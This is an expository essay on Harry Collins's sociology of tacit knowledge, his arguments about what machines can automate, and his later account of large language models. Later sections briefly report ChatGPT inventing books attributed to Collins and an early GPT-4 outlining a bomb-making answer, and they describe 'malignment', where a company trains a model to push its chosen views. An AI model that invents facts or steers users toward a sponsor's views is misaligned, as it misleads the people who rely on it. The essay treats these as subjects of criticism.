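# Harry Collins on tacit knowledge and the limits of AI automation

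## The three kinds of tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person or group uses but has not made, or cannot make, explicit. Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist turned philosopher, made the idea famous with the remark that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was a familiar face, which people can pick out among thousands without being able to say how. Harry Collins, a British sociologist of science at Cardiff University, has worked on the subject since the early 1970s, largely by studying physicists in their laboratories. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), he argues that the term covers three different things. Some knowledge is tacit only because nobody has stated it. Some is tacit because human bodies and brains cannot use a statement of it. And some belongs to a social group, so people acquire it by living among the group's members. Collins thinks that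 only this collective knowledge is an obstacle to automation.

### The laser builders

In the 1970s, seven British laboratories were trying to copy a new design, the transversely excited atmospheric-pressure carbon dioxide (TEA) laser, which laboratories in the United States had already made to work. Collins visited six of the seven. In *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, the philosopher Tim Thornton (2013) quotes the main finding, that no scientist got a laser working from published or other written sources alone. Everyone who succeeded had picked up something essential through personal contact and discussion. According to Cardiff University's *Publications* page, Bob Harrison, who wrote up the episode with Collins in 1975, had enormous difficulty building a second laser even though the first, which he had built himself, stood on the other side of the room.

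Part of the trouble was the wire used as the laser's top lead. Its inductance (its tendency to oppose a sudden change of current) turned out to matter, and a short lead keeps it low. Early builders did not necessarily know this, but they copied an existing laser, including its short lead, and the copy worked.

Collins had never heard of Polanyi when he did this research. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins (2011) recalls that he first described laser building as something like learning a new language, an idea he took from Thomas Kuhn's "paradigms" and Ludwig Wittgenstein's "forms of life". A referee told him that he was writing about tacit knowledge, and he changed his subtitle to match. He came to think the label had both benefits and drawbacks. Polanyi wrote about personal knowledge and individual discovery, whereas Collins wanted to know how knowledge spreads through groups.

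### What counts as explicit

When Collins began the 2010 book, he told people that a first draft would take about four weeks, but it took two years. One obstacle was that, as far as he could find, nobody had worked out what explicit knowledge is, so the first half of the book is about that.

Collins's classification starts from what he calls "strings". A string is any physical thing with a pattern, such as ink on a page, sound waves in air, or the marks the sea leaves on a beach. A string can have effects, as a key does on a lock, but it has meaning only when somebody interprets it. Collins wanted a word with as little content as possible, because "symbol" and "icon" already imply some meaning, and an account of how meaning is conveyed should not begin by assuming it.

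Knowledge is explicit when people can pass it on through strings in the right circumstances, and Collins lists four ways to make it explicit. Elaboration means supplying a longer string, as when a recipe that fails in one line works in ten. Transformation turns one string into another that people can read, as in deciphering a code. Mechanisation means building a machine that carries out the process, and explanation means giving a scientific account of its causes. Collins admits that he put the list together by hard labour and would prefer a theory that made it obvious why there are exactly four ways.

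### Relational, somatic and collective knowledge

Relational tacit knowledge is tacit, in Collins's phrase, "for no deep reason". Sometimes people keep secrets. Sometimes an expert does not realise what a newcomer needs to hear, and the newcomer does not know what to ask, which Collins calls "mismatched saliences". Timothy Amidon's *Troubling the Tacit* (2022) lists two more varieties from Collins's book: knowledge that a teacher has to convey by pointing at an object, and knowledge that the person who has it does not recognise as important, such as the short top lead. People can make any of this explicit, at least a bit at a time, and once they have, nothing about it prevents a machine from using it.

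Keith Taber (2013), in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, thinks relational knowledge is not tacit at all. If one person knows a thing and fails to mention it, the knowledge is explicit for that person, and the other person is merely ignorant. That seems right about secrets but is less convincing about the lasers, where the people handing over the design could not have mentioned the top lead because they had not noticed it either. Collins keeps the category for a practical reason. Until somebody spells it out, relational knowledge seems to a learner exactly like the deeper kinds, since the only way to get it is to spend time with people who have it. He says this is why his earlier writings did not separate the three kinds.

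Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the human body. Skilled typists slow down if they think about where the keys are, so a written guide to the keyboard does not help them type at speed. Collins regards this as a fact about human beings rather than about typing, since a machine that scans a clean page and types it out again can be as fast as any typist. Scientists and engineers can therefore make somatic knowledge explicit in principle, even though the people who have the skill could not follow the instructions. A machine can also do the job, though in a different way, as Stephen Turner notes in his summary of Collins in *Introduction* (2014).

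Collective tacit knowledge includes how to speak a language, how close to walk to a stranger, and when a rule may be broken. It is hard to put into words because, as Collins puts it, following Wittgenstein, rules can never contain all the rules for their own application. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10, 12, 14, 16, but at a sports match the right continuation may be "who do we appreciate?" The numbers alone don't determine which is right. People who have grown up in the society know, and their knowledge changes as the society does. Collins calls an action polimorphic when its movements have to change with the social situation in this way. He says nobody can yet foresee how a machine would come to perform such actions as members of the society do.

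In *A Clinical Perspective on Tacit Knowledge and Its Varieties*, Stephen Henry applies the scheme to a patient with a rash. The doctor is running late and doesn't notice that the patient is annoyed about the wait. This knowledge is relational, because the patient could have told the doctor. Suppose also that the rash comes and goes with small changes in body temperature and antibody levels. No patient can sense those changes, but an instrument could record them and perhaps yield an equation, so this knowledge is somatic. The judgement that a rash is bad enough to take to a doctor is collective. That threshold differs from one culture to another, and any diagnostic flow chart takes it for granted.

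### The bicycle

Polanyi's best-known case was riding a bicycle, and he supplied a formula for it. A rider who begins to tip through an angle α should steer into a curve on the side of the tilt, with a radius r proportional to the square of the speed v divided by the angle:

r ∼ v²/α

The rule comes from the balance between the sideways effect of the turn and the pull of gravity, which occurs when v²/r = g tan α, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For small angles in radians, this gives r ≈ v²/(gα). At five metres per second, with a tilt of 0.1 radians (about six degrees), the rider needs a curve with a radius of roughly 25 metres.

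Nobody rides by using this formula, because there is no time to do the calculation. If the combined weight of bicycle and rider is centred a metre above the ground, an uncorrected tilt nearly triples every third of a second. A robot with fast enough reactions might manage, however, so Collins concludes that the obstacle is in the rider, not the task. He makes the same point by imagining a bicycle on the Moon, where weaker gravity would make it topple more slowly and a person might be able to steer by the formula. A small asteroid would be a better example, since the Moon's gravity, a sixth of the Earth's, would slow the fall by a factor of only about two and a half. People's experience of cycling depends on the bodies and planet they happen to have, which is why Collins thinks it is a mistake to study knowledge by studying human experience.

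Riding a bicycle on a busy street takes more than balance. The rider has to know what a driver's glance means, who gives way in practice rather than in law, and how much pushing in the locals will tolerate. In a 2010 essay for *New Scientist*, quoted by the weblog Knowledge Problem (2010), Collins says that these unspoken conventions "vary hugely from place to place", and also between times and cultures. He makes a similar complaint about Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus's well-known five-stage model of how people learn to drive, which treats traffic as one more thing to master after engine sounds and gears. Amidon quotes him as objecting that traffic differs between countries, whereas changing gear is much the same everywhere.

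### The baker

Collins is classifying the ingredients of an activity, not whole occupations such as typist or diplomat, and the three kinds usually occur together. Charles Lowney, a philosopher who reviewed the book, took a master craftsman's skill as an example of relational knowledge and objected that craftsmen also improvise and judge. Collins replied that he had never put craftsmen in any one category.

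Collins's own example is the master baker. In 1995 the management scholars Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi described how a manufacturer had captured a master baker's tacit knowledge in a home bread-making machine and its manual. Rodrigo Ribeiro and Collins tested this claim in a 2007 paper by making bread with and without such a machine and comparing the actions involved. According to Cardiff University's summary, the machine reproduces the mechanical counterpart of only a few of the baker's actions, and the rest of its success depends on contributions from other people whom the master baker does not need. In the 2010 book Collins allows that machinery can do much of the baker's work. But he argues that it cannot judge how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable, because that depends on what a particular society will accept as bread.

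He makes the same point about martial arts. A fighter could win a bout by hitting the opponent over the head with a baseball bat. The movements are easy to describe, but using the bat would still be wrong, because the criteria come from the sport's community rather than the fighter's body.

### Whose knowledge is it?

Thornton thinks that the scheme does not classify knowledge at all. In the *New Scientist* essay, Collins infers from the robot that balancing is "not quite so tacit after all". This is strange, because a cyclist's knowledge of balancing does not change when an engineer gets a robot to ride by Polanyi's formula, yet on Collins's account it becomes less tacit. Thornton calls this "action at a distance". Typing raises the same problem, since an expert who touch-types, a beginner who hunts for each letter and a robot that knows nothing can all produce the same page. A theory of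 knowledge ought to distinguish between them, but in Thornton's view Collins describes only the typing. Thornton also doubts the laser example, since the people in the story copied the top lead and seem to have known nothing about it.

Polanyi distinguished a task from the knowledge of how to do it. In an essay reproduced on the website *The Competitiveness of Nations*, he allows that researchers may discover how cyclists keep their balance, but adds that people can know how to cycle without knowing this. Henry makes a related point in his otherwise admiring review, arguing that whether knowledge is tacit depends on how it functions for the people who rely on it.

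Thornton's paper appeared in a journal issue devoted to Collins's work, and Collins answered the contributors there in *Refining the Tacit* (2013). His earlier reply to Henry and Lowney contains an answer of sorts. Collins says there that a piece of knowledge can be tacit at one time and explicit at another, and that it is "still tacit when it is tacit", which affects how people pass it on. On that view he could drop the phrase about being less tacit. The robot shows that balancing is explicable, and the cyclist's own knowledge stays as it was. This may be enough for a question about automation, which concerns the tasks a machine could take over. But it means Collins offers little help with how skilled people know what they know. He comes close to conceding this when he grants that his wish to treat knowledge as a kind of stuff and his view that only humans know anything are "not quite squared-away".

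### Is the claim about machines true by definition?

Counting mechanisation as a way of making knowledge explicit creates a different problem. If collective tacit knowledge is whatever nobody can make explicit, and building a machine to do a job makes the relevant knowledge explicit, then it is true by definition that no machine can do a job that requires collective tacit knowledge. If a machine ever did a job thought to require such knowledge, it would follow that the job had needed only relational or somatic knowledge.

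The charge of circularity is partly right. Collins grades the three kinds as weak, medium and strong according to how far they resist being made explicit, and mechanisation is one of his tests. But he also identifies collective knowledge by where it resides and how people acquire it. An observer can decide that the traffic habits of Naples belong to the people of Naples, and that newcomers learn them by driving there, before anyone tries to automate a car. Whether a machine could cope is then an open question. Collins offers the division as a claim that events could falsify, and it becomes circular only if its defenders respond to each success in automation by moving the task into another category.

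Collins's reason for counting machines as explications is also weaker than it looks. He tells Lowney that nobody would build a machine unless they could use and interpret it, so a working machine is more than one string turned into another. That fits a robot whose designer has programmed it with Polanyi's formula, but it fits much less well if engineers train a machine on examples and cannot say afterwards how it does the job. The task would then be mechanised, but people still could not tell one another how to do it.

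In his reply to Henry and Lowney, Collins also qualifies his claim. Henry had credited him with showing that collective knowledge can "never" be made wholly explicit, and the *New Scientist* essay itself described the conventions of traffic as "unknowable to any entity but humans". The reply is more modest. It holds that people can explicate relational and somatic knowledge in principle, but cannot explicate collective knowledge "as far as we can foresee". By this Collins means that nobody will get there by incremental steps from what is known now. He says there is "no prophecy in the book", and that some genius may produce a scientific explanation of the social tomorrow. He compares the social to gravity in Newton's day, which had obvious effects but no known mechanism. This wording protects him against the charge of dogmatism, but it also gives critics a specific claim to challenge, namely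 that steady progress by known methods will not succeed.

### Does a group know anything?

Collins means the word "collective" literally. He describes the brains in a society, linked by speech, as one large neural network in which the knowledge resides, and the individual as a parasite feeding on it. Taber finds the metaphor backwards, because without the parasites there would be no host. He also doubts that the linked brains form a neural network. Neurons in one brain pass signals to each other directly, whereas one person's thought reaches another only after someone has put it into words or gestures and someone else has interpreted them, a process that is intermittent and noisy. Turner (2013), in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, objects more generally that Collins's evidence shows people learning from one another, which is a social fact, but Collins concludes from it that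 something collective exists over and above them.

Even if Turner's objection is correct, Collins's argument about machines could largely stand. If people acquire these abilities only through dealings with others, a machine without such dealings still has a problem, wherever the knowledge is located. Taber's alternative is more awkward for Collins. Taber suggests that if individuals can detect the cues to what is appropriate, somebody could in principle codify those cues and program them into a machine. Collins can answer that a list of cues will run into the same regress as a list of rules. But a cyclist crosses a junction in Naples using one brain, however it was trained, so at least one kind of physical system can hold enough of the collective's knowledge to do this.

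## Why Collins thinks machines lack collective knowledge

The cyclist at the junction in Naples had to learn from other people how to cross it. Collins's argument about machines depends on how that kind of learning happens, and he developed it over three books, each written with the AI of its time in view. *Artificial Experts* (1990) appeared during the boom in expert systems, programs whose rules came largely from interviews with human specialists. *The Shape of Actions* (1998), written with the philosopher Martin Kusch, sorted human actions by whether copying the movements is enough to copy the action. *Artifictional Intelligence* (2018) took on deep learning, in which engineers train large neural networks on huge collections of data. Put together, the argument has four premises:

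1. Fluent speech and much skilled work consist of polimorphic actions, whose movements have to change with the social situation.
2. Knowing what a situation calls for is collective tacit knowledge, and it changes as the group changes.
3. People acquire this knowledge only through socialisation, by living or working among the group's members.
4. No known design of machine undergoes socialisation.

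Therefore no machine that anyone can now foresee will match people in work of this kind.

Collins's premises about people do not by themselves establish his conclusion about machines. If the way humans balance on a bicycle has no bearing on whether a robot can do it, the way humans learn manners might seem just as irrelevant. Collins addresses this objection in *The New Orthodoxy*, a working paper from about 2008. Engineers can make a machine balance by other methods, but the only known way to produce a socially competent being is to bring it up in a society. The argument would fail if somebody found another way.

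### Salutes and greetings

A soldier tries to salute the same way every time. Anything that reproduces the movement mimics the salute, but Collins would not say it has saluted, because an action also needs an intention. Dialling a set telephone number is mimeomorphic too, as is a golf swing, an example from the 1998 book that the software tester Michael Bolton cites on the weblog DevelopSense.

Greetings, by contrast, have to vary. Someone who greeted a colleague with exactly the same words, tone and nod every morning would soon seem to be doing something else, perhaps making a joke. What counts as a greeting also depends on who hears it. Collins says he can greet his beloved after a long absence with the words "you bastard" and expect her to hear a declaration of love. Almost anyone else would take them badly. The same movement can also be used for different actions. A signature, for example,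 may pay a bill, finish a love letter or surrender a country. The spelling of "polimorphic" is a pun on two Greek words, *polys* (many) and *polis* (city).

An outsider who understands nothing about a society can still learn its mimeomorphic actions by noting which movements bring which results, much as birdwatchers have learned to use bird calls. Collins argues that a machine could not learn greetings this way, by noting which ones go with which situations, because it would again face the regress of rules, which AI researchers know as the frame problem. A program with one recipe for dinner parties (bring a bottle of wine) and another for restaurants (buy one) needs a further recipe for deciding which of the two it is at. This objection is strong against programs made of written rules but weaker against systems that learn from examples, because children also learn largely from examples and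 manage without ever completing the regress.

### Repair and the Surrender

Automation can take over the mimeomorphic part of a job and leave the rest. Bolton noted in 2011 that most North American drivers had already handed gear changing over to the car but still judged for themselves when to merge or break the letter of a traffic law. Engineers may fail even at the mimeomorphic part, since some of these actions are too physically complicated to mechanise, as Collins, Gerard de Vries and Wiebe Bijker pointed out in *Ways of going on*, a 1997 paper on medical skill. But that is a different sort of difficulty, and better engineering may remove it.

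A machine can also take over polimorphic work without collective knowledge, provided that the people around it have enough. According to the publisher's description of *Artificial Experts*, a machine can pass for one of us if we help it out or overlook its mistakes. Collins calls a machine used in this way a social prosthesis. It does part of the job and the people around it make up the difference, as the body does for an artificial limb. For example, when a spell-checker marks a word that the writer misspelled on purpose, the writer ignores the mark, and nobody thinks of this as repairing the machine's output.

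Collins's argument is not enough to forecast job losses. An employer can dismiss a translator whose work is thoroughly polimorphic if customers are willing to work out what the machine's translation means. Such a dismissal would not show that his argument is wrong.

Collins worries that people will stop doing the repairs and defer to the machine instead, which he calls "the Surrender". Timms (2018), in *Computer says*, a review for the British Psychological Society, retells Collins's example of an airline's system that did not recognise "Harry" and "Harold" Collins as the same person, so he had to buy a new ticket. Any check-in clerk could have seen the mistake. Timms thinks that Collins is wrong to blame the computer, because it only applies rules that people devised, and that the real danger is the power it gives to people in large organisations. The two diagnoses are fairly compatible,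 because a clerk who sees the mistake but has no authority to correct it must still make the passenger pay twice.

### Passing as a physicist

The third premise, that people acquire collective knowledge only through socialisation, leaves open how much of a group's life a newcomer has to share. Collins drew his answer from about a decade of fieldwork, begun in the mid-1990s, with physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, which are faint ripples in space-time. He could not do their calculations or build their apparatus, but he found that he could argue with them about physics. He called this ability interactional expertise. He and his Cardiff colleague Robert Evans drew from it what they call the strong interactional hypothesis (Collins and Evans 2015, *Expertise Revisited I*), which holds that a person who has only talked with the practitioners can do as well as a practitioner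 in any test that uses language alone.

Collins and Evans tested the hypothesis with Imitation Games. Their first subjects were colour-blind people, who have spent their lives among others who talk about colour. Collins told Scientific American, in *Scientists Know Better Than You*, that judges with normal colour vision could not tell them apart from people who see colour. For comparison, Collins, Evans and colleagues (2006) report in *Experiments with interactional expertise* that people without this long exposure to a group's talk did give themselves away. Later, blind people pretending to be sighted did much better than sighted people pretending to be blind. This surprised Collins and Evans, who had expected the hypothesis to fail there.

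Collins also took the test himself. A gravitational-wave physicist set seven questions, and Collins and another physicist answered them by email. Nine more physicists in the field then read the paired answers, knowing that one of the two was Collins. Seven could not tell which, and two picked Collins as the physicist. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins 2016) reports these figures, which match a news agency report from the time, *Faking it for physicists* (2006). *Nature* ran the story, by Jim Giles, as "Sociologist fools physics judges", but Collins objects that he was showing real understanding, not playing a hoax. The conditions did help him, because the rules barred mathematical questions, nobody asked personal ones (such as who had supervised his doctorate), and the organisers edited out giveaways of style.

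By 2015 he was attending about one meeting a year, and he tried again with eight new questions and more people. Markers gave each answer one to four points, for a maximum of 32. The table shows the average totals.

| Who answered | Marked by 4 gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marked by 2 other social scientists | Marked by Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
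| 3 gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |
| 3 other physicists from the same department | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |

The numbers in the table are tiny. The third row covers astronomers and astrophysicists who worked down the corridor from the specialists. The best of them had relied on seminars, papers read for review committees and popular articles, and scored about as well as the social scientists. Their physics training and some reading did not make up for the time they had not spent with the specialists. But none of them had set out to learn the field from its literature, so the result is weak evidence about how far a determined reader could get.

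Collins lost marks on a question about why a future detector should go underground. He thought the main reason was wind, which changes the density of the air and so its gravitational pull on the mirrors. Even a shallow tunnel would avoid that problem. This had been the accepted view a decade earlier, but physicists had since decided that ripples in the ground were the serious problem, and escaping those means digging much deeper. Collins calls this an iconic example of what happens when an outsider stops mixing with a community. It does show that the group's knowledge changed without him, but he documents the change with two review articles, from 2000 and 2011, so he could have learned of it by reading.

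Collins has a better example in a 1996 paper by Joseph Weber, a pioneer of gravitational-wave research. Other physicists had come to reject Weber's claims to have detected the waves, and his standing had fallen so low that they ignored the paper. When Collins asked around, he found that he was the only person who had read it. To an outsider, though, it looked like possible Nobel Prize material, and in 2015 it still got through the automatic screening of the main online archive for physics preprints. Neither a person nor a machine could have told from the text alone that physicists ignored it. Collins has since told the story so often that anyone can now learn about this paper from his books, but he could fairly reply that there will be no book about the next such paper when it appears.

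### Dreyfus and the body

Collins's idea of interactional expertise put him at odds with Hubert Dreyfus, the best-known philosophical critic of AI. Dreyfus argued from 1967 onwards that computers would need bodies to be intelligent, because people understand the world by moving around in it and using things. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat replied with the case of Madeleine, a woman the neurologist Oliver Sacks had described. Madeleine had been blind and severely disabled from birth, yet she had learned to speak fluently through conversation. Dreyfus and the philosopher Evan Selinger answered that she still had a body, with a front and a back and a sense of its own position.

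Collins sided with Lenat, and explained the case by separating the group from the individual. A language depends on the bodies of the people who speak it. If human knees did not bend as they do, there would be no chairs to talk about. But a single speaker can learn to talk about chairs without being able to sit on one. Collins imagines that a lion cub able to converse and brought up among people would learn to recognise chairs "in spite of its funny legs", because most of its friends would sit on them. Collins takes Dreyfus's view to imply that a sports coach would be no good without having played at the highest level, but many coaches have not played at that level.

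Collins (2020) later admitted, in *Interactional Imogen*, that he had accepted Lenat's argument too hastily. Unlike a computer, Madeleine had a human brain, which evolved along with human bodies and speech. Cats and dogs grow up in much the same surroundings as children but never learn to talk, so a learner needs the right kind of brain as well as human company. But Collins also concludes that if engineers could build a machine that worked like a human brain, it could in principle be socialised through talk alone and then pass even the most demanding Turing test. This is more favourable to AI than anything in Dreyfus. He thought deep learning showed promise but was "not there yet".

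This makes a machine that works only with language much more plausible than it was on Dreyfus's account. It also makes the argument depend heavily on its fourth premise.

### "I field at short leg"

The claim that no known machine undergoes socialisation was easy to defend when the machines in question were expert systems. Collins (2024) recalls in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* that their builders described a community's knowledge from outside and wrote the description down as rules. He was equally critical of Cog, a humanoid robot built by Rodney Brooks. Dreyfus objected that Cog's body was not human enough, whereas Collins complained that Brooks had not begun to think about how to socialise it. He argued that rewards and punishments would not be enough, since even a human baby raised with nothing else would not become a competent adult.

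Deep learning was harder to argue against because it learns patterns from what people have written. Collins's evidence in the 2018 book included a translation test, which Baum (2020) describes in the review *Deep Learning and the Sociology of Human-Level Artificial Intelligence*. Collins used Google Translate to put English phrases into another language and back again. One was "I field at short leg", which a cricketer says to mean standing in a particular position close to the batter. The phrase came back intact from Hindi and Afrikaans, whose speakers include many cricket followers. From French it came back as "I plant with short leg", and from Chinese as "I'm on short legs". When Baum tried Chinese again for the review, the result was "I am in short leg field".

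Baum, an American who does not know what a short leg is, could tell at once that this was wrong, because "field" had turned from a verb into a noun. This weakens the example as evidence for Collins, because if someone who was never socialised into cricket can spot the error, a lack of that socialisation does not explain why the system made it. Baum attributes the error to the system's lack of any internal model of grammar or of the game. The test also confuses fluency with the ability to translate, which Collins himself treats as separate. A person may be fluent in two languages and still find that something said in one has no equivalent in the other.

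The example is also dated. Current language models have trained on vast quantities of text, including cricket reports, and would probably not mistake short leg for a limb. If so, the fault was fixed without socialising any machine among cricketers. Collins also cited a New York contest built on Winograd schemas, short puzzles that require common sense to identify what a pronoun refers to. By his account, AI companies either stayed away or did very badly. Language models have since mastered such puzzles too. The earlier failures showed that the systems of the time were poor at language, but not that only socialisation could improve them.

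### A stricter Turing test

Collins wants to settle the matter with a Turing test that is hard to pass by luck or charm, not with a handful of awkward phrases. The judges must know they are in a test, because an unsuspecting person will unwittingly repair the flaws in what the machine produces. Baum, drawing on the 2018 book, adds that the judges should be highly skilled and free to ask about anything over a long period.

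In *The New Orthodoxy* Collins suggests that a simple editing exercise would be enough to test a machine. A competent judge writes short passages, and a person and a machine each correct them. His example is "My spell-checker will correct weerd processor but won't correct world processor". A good editor leaves "weerd" and "world" alone because the sentence is about spelling mistakes and needs them. To see this, the editor has to follow the argument of the whole paragraph. A bigger table of permitted word pairs might handle this sentence but not the next one the judge thought up, and any fixed table would go out of date as the language changed. Judges would also have to keep writing new passages, because a machine may already have processed the published ones.

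It is a fair test of whether a machine can use language as members of a society do, and it makes Collins's argument falsifiable. It cannot show how a machine that passes acquired its ability. If a machine passed without anything Collins would call socialisation, the third premise could still be true of people, but it would no longer be a reason to expect machines to fall short.

### Baum's objections

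Baum welcomes a sociologist's view of AI but doubts that machines need to take part in society as fully as Collins thinks. Around 2009, Baum and two colleagues asked specialists in artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can reason across a wide range of subjects, whether such a system would need a physical robot body, a virtual one, or only a minimal connection through text or voice. Most thought the minimal connection would probably be enough. Baum suspects they were right, though he calls the question difficult to resolve. He expects Collins to disagree, because Collins stresses face-to-face contact in the 2018 book and even wonders whether robots would have to share meals with people.

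Collins could accept most of this, since he himself uses Madeleine and the colour-blind subjects as evidence that a speaker can manage with very little of the usual bodily experience. He could add that the survey question was about bodies, not about belonging to a community. The specialists' answer doesn't distinguish between a text-only system that has had years of conversation with people who correct it and come to know it and one that has had none. His stress on meals and meetings is harder to reconcile with his other work, unless he means only that most of the talking happens there.

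Baum's complaint about the book's technical side is more serious. The book has little on how AI systems work, less on the alternatives to deep learning, and a short bibliography, about half of which is Collins's own writing. Collins could reply that he is specifying what any technique would have to achieve, and that a sociologist is well placed to do that. This would defend the first three premises, but the fourth is a claim about the designs that engineers have or can foresee, and nobody can support it without examining them. Baum still thought in 2020 that Collins was probably right that deep learning could not master human language.

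## How Collins revised the argument for large language models

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Collins could no longer say that machines lacked fluent language. ChatGPT is a large language model. To build one, engineers first give a neural network a vast amount of text and have it estimate, at each point, how likely every possible next word is. They then adjust the network's weights to make the actual next word slightly more probable. After training on trillions of words, the network can continue almost any passage. The engineers then train it on human feedback by having people write sample answers and rank alternatives, and adjusting the network towards the answers people prefer. More recently, they have added practice on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result.

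Collins compares the first stage to predictive text. He typed a few sentences about an imaginary country called "typlop grubston", and his word processor soon began to complete the name. He calls this kind of learning "implicit supervision", because people put the patterns in the text, even if nobody marks the machine's guesses. He accepts that it brings neural networks nearer to socialisation than any earlier AI, and he thinks that is why they work so well. The rules in an expert system went out of date as the language changed, whereas a network can pick up new usages from new text. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (2026), Collins and Simon Thorne, a computer scientist at Cardiff Metropolitan University, even call the success of these systems a triumph for the sociology of knowledge.

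The concession changes the fourth premise of Collins's argument, which was that no known machine undergoes socialisation. He now argues that language models have a substitute for socialisation, but that it lacks what people rely on to tell good information from bad. In one of his first examples, he asked ChatGPT who he was, and it listed six books as his. One had the wrong date and a mistake in the title, one did not seem to exist, and two were altered versions of books by other people.

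### Groups within groups

To explain what is missing, Collins compares society to a cauliflower, whose florets consist of smaller florets. He calls this the fractal model, after the geometrical shapes whose parts resemble the whole. The top level consists of abilities that nearly everyone in a society has, such as speaking the language and knowing what counts as clean or dirty. Scientists form a group within society, physicists a group within science, and gravitational-wave physicists a group within physics. A person belongs to many groups and enters each by picking up tacit knowledge from the people already in it. People with brown hair are not a group in this sense, because there is nothing to pick up and anyone could pretend to be one of them by lying.

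People normally enter these groups in three stages. In primary socialisation, a small child learns to speak and acquires its first moral ideas at home. Secondary socialisation happens at school and includes reading and writing. Tertiary socialisation takes place in universities, apprenticeships and specialist jobs. According to Collins, a language model starts most of the way through the secondary stage, with written language, and then takes in the output of every group on the internet at once.

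Collins speculates that the first thing a child learns at home is truth. A parent who calls the same object a rattle every time teaches a baby that the world contains stable things with right names. If the parent called it a rattle on Monday and a dog on Tuesday, the child would learn neither the names nor that there was anything to get right. Collins sees the beginnings of morality here, since he thinks "learning language is learning to tell the truth". Research scientists go through something similar as adults. A team that has found something new must agree on what it is looking at, which requires its members to trust one another's reports and be careful about admitting strangers. The internet has no such boundaries, and people with eccentric views can attract a large following there and make money from it.

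Collins moves too quickly from learning names to learning morals. A child who can reliably name a rattle knows which statements about it would be true, but learning not to make false ones is a separate lesson, which competent liars haven't learned despite knowing what is true.

He also exaggerates the disorder of the internet when he says it has "no stability, no constancy and no truth". Written sources agree about the names of ordinary objects and the height of Everest. Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) take a milder view in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, where they expect language models to give mainstream answers to most technical questions because the mainstream dominates online. Two physics professors on the team marked ChatGPT 5.1's answers to eleven questions about established physics, giving each between six and ten out of ten. If Collins is right that models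 lack something, the lack should matter most where written sources conflict or do not yet exist.

### The newborn who can read

Collins argues that a lack of primary socialisation would cause trouble even in a conscious being. Many critics would say that ChatGPT fabricates because it is a statistical engine with no consciousness or grasp of meaning, so its upbringing is irrelevant. Collins replies with a thought experiment in which a human baby is born, by a miracle, able to read, and its only introduction to the world is the whole of the internet. The baby would be conscious, but nobody would have brought it up. Collins says we have no idea how it would choose what to read, and that without guidance it would form no stable picture of the world.

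One difficulty is the newborn's miraculous ability to read. On Collins's account, children acquire words and a sense of a stable world in the same process, so a newborn who understood the written word "rattle" would already have some of what its parents were supposed to supply. If it only recognised the shapes of letters, it could not read, and its confusion would not show what happens when something learns from text.

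Collins is also guessing at the outcome of the thought experiment. He admits that the baby would have limited powers, so it could read only a minute fraction of what a model trains on. A model can learn which sources usually agree with one another, but the baby might never read enough to notice. The thought experiment makes it plausible that consciousness alone would not be enough to sort reliable text from unreliable text, but it gives much less reason to think that a system without a childhood could never do so.

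### Bringing up a model backwards

Collins calls training on human feedback "retrospective socialisation". Developers act as substitute parents to the model, but only after it has read everything. He cites an example from OpenAI's own report, in which an early version of GPT-4 outlined an answer to a question about making a bomb and a later version refused. Collins also cites a *Time* investigation which found that OpenAI had sent tens of thousands of pieces of text to a firm in Kenya, where workers labelled the toxic ones. He takes this as a sign that many societies share basic moral categories, since Kenyan workers could supply them for a product aimed largely at Western users.

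Collins describes this as a return to old-fashioned AI, in which people write the rules by hand. Developers do write some rules, but when people rank answers, they give the network examples of good judgement, and it applies what it learns to questions that nobody ranked. Parents do something similar when they correct a child. Collins acknowledges the resemblance, but says that children already have ideas of truth and consistency for the corrections to build on. He has no experimental evidence on whether it matters for a machine that such ideas come before the corrections, though an experiment could settle the question.

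His political worry does not depend on the answer. A company that can train a model to drop harmful material can also train it to promote whatever view the company chooses. Collins and colleagues call this possibility "malignment". Families make mistakes too, but a model's mistakes can reach hundreds of millions of people.

In the 2024 paper Collins suggests bringing up a machine in an ordinary family, much as researchers once tried to teach language to the apes Washoe and Nim Chimpsky. The machine would have to understand speech and recognise objects, which he no longer considers beyond future technology. Current models can do both. He warns that even such an upbringing might not produce a moral sense, but finds it hard to see what else would.

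### Out of date before publication

An anonymous referee thought the 2024 paper was out of date before it appeared. A newer version of ChatGPT had not repeated the mistakes about Collins's books. The referee also said that newer models stayed up to date, whereas training had stopped in 2021 for the version Collins discussed.

Collins printed his reply as the second part of the paper. He pointed out that one good answer proved little, since chance or a simple check against book lists could explain it, and that the *Financial Times* was still reporting fabrications in April 2024. If developers had found a deeper solution, he wanted to know how it worked. He compared himself to Dreyfus, who had wrongly predicted that computers would not beat chess grandmasters. Collins thought Dreyfus had still helped people see that the winning machines did not play as humans do. He argued that outside critics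 should name something developers will never manage without first doing something else, and that everyone learns something if the critics turn out to be wrong.

That is a good defence of criticism from outside, provided that the critic accepts results that contradict him. Collins had said that a machine would need something like primary socialisation to acquire a human sense of truth. A model that stopped fabricating without such socialisation would be evidence against him, even if the company kept its method secret, so he asked too much when he wanted the referee to supply the mechanism. He admitted that he wished he understood "the transformer", the network design these models depend on, and that he would have no hope of passing an Imitation Game about AI. These admissions support Baum's earlier complaint that Collins knew too little about the technology to rule out what it might do.

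### Thirteen kinds of failure

In June 2026 Collins, Thorne, Paul Newbury and Robert Evans published a classification of 13 kinds of error that language models make, with an example of each. They hope the list is complete, and they trace all the errors to where models get their information. Three kinds are failures of reflexivity, meaning that a system does not assess its knowledge before it answers. Four concern how models interact with people, and the other six are simple technical mistakes.

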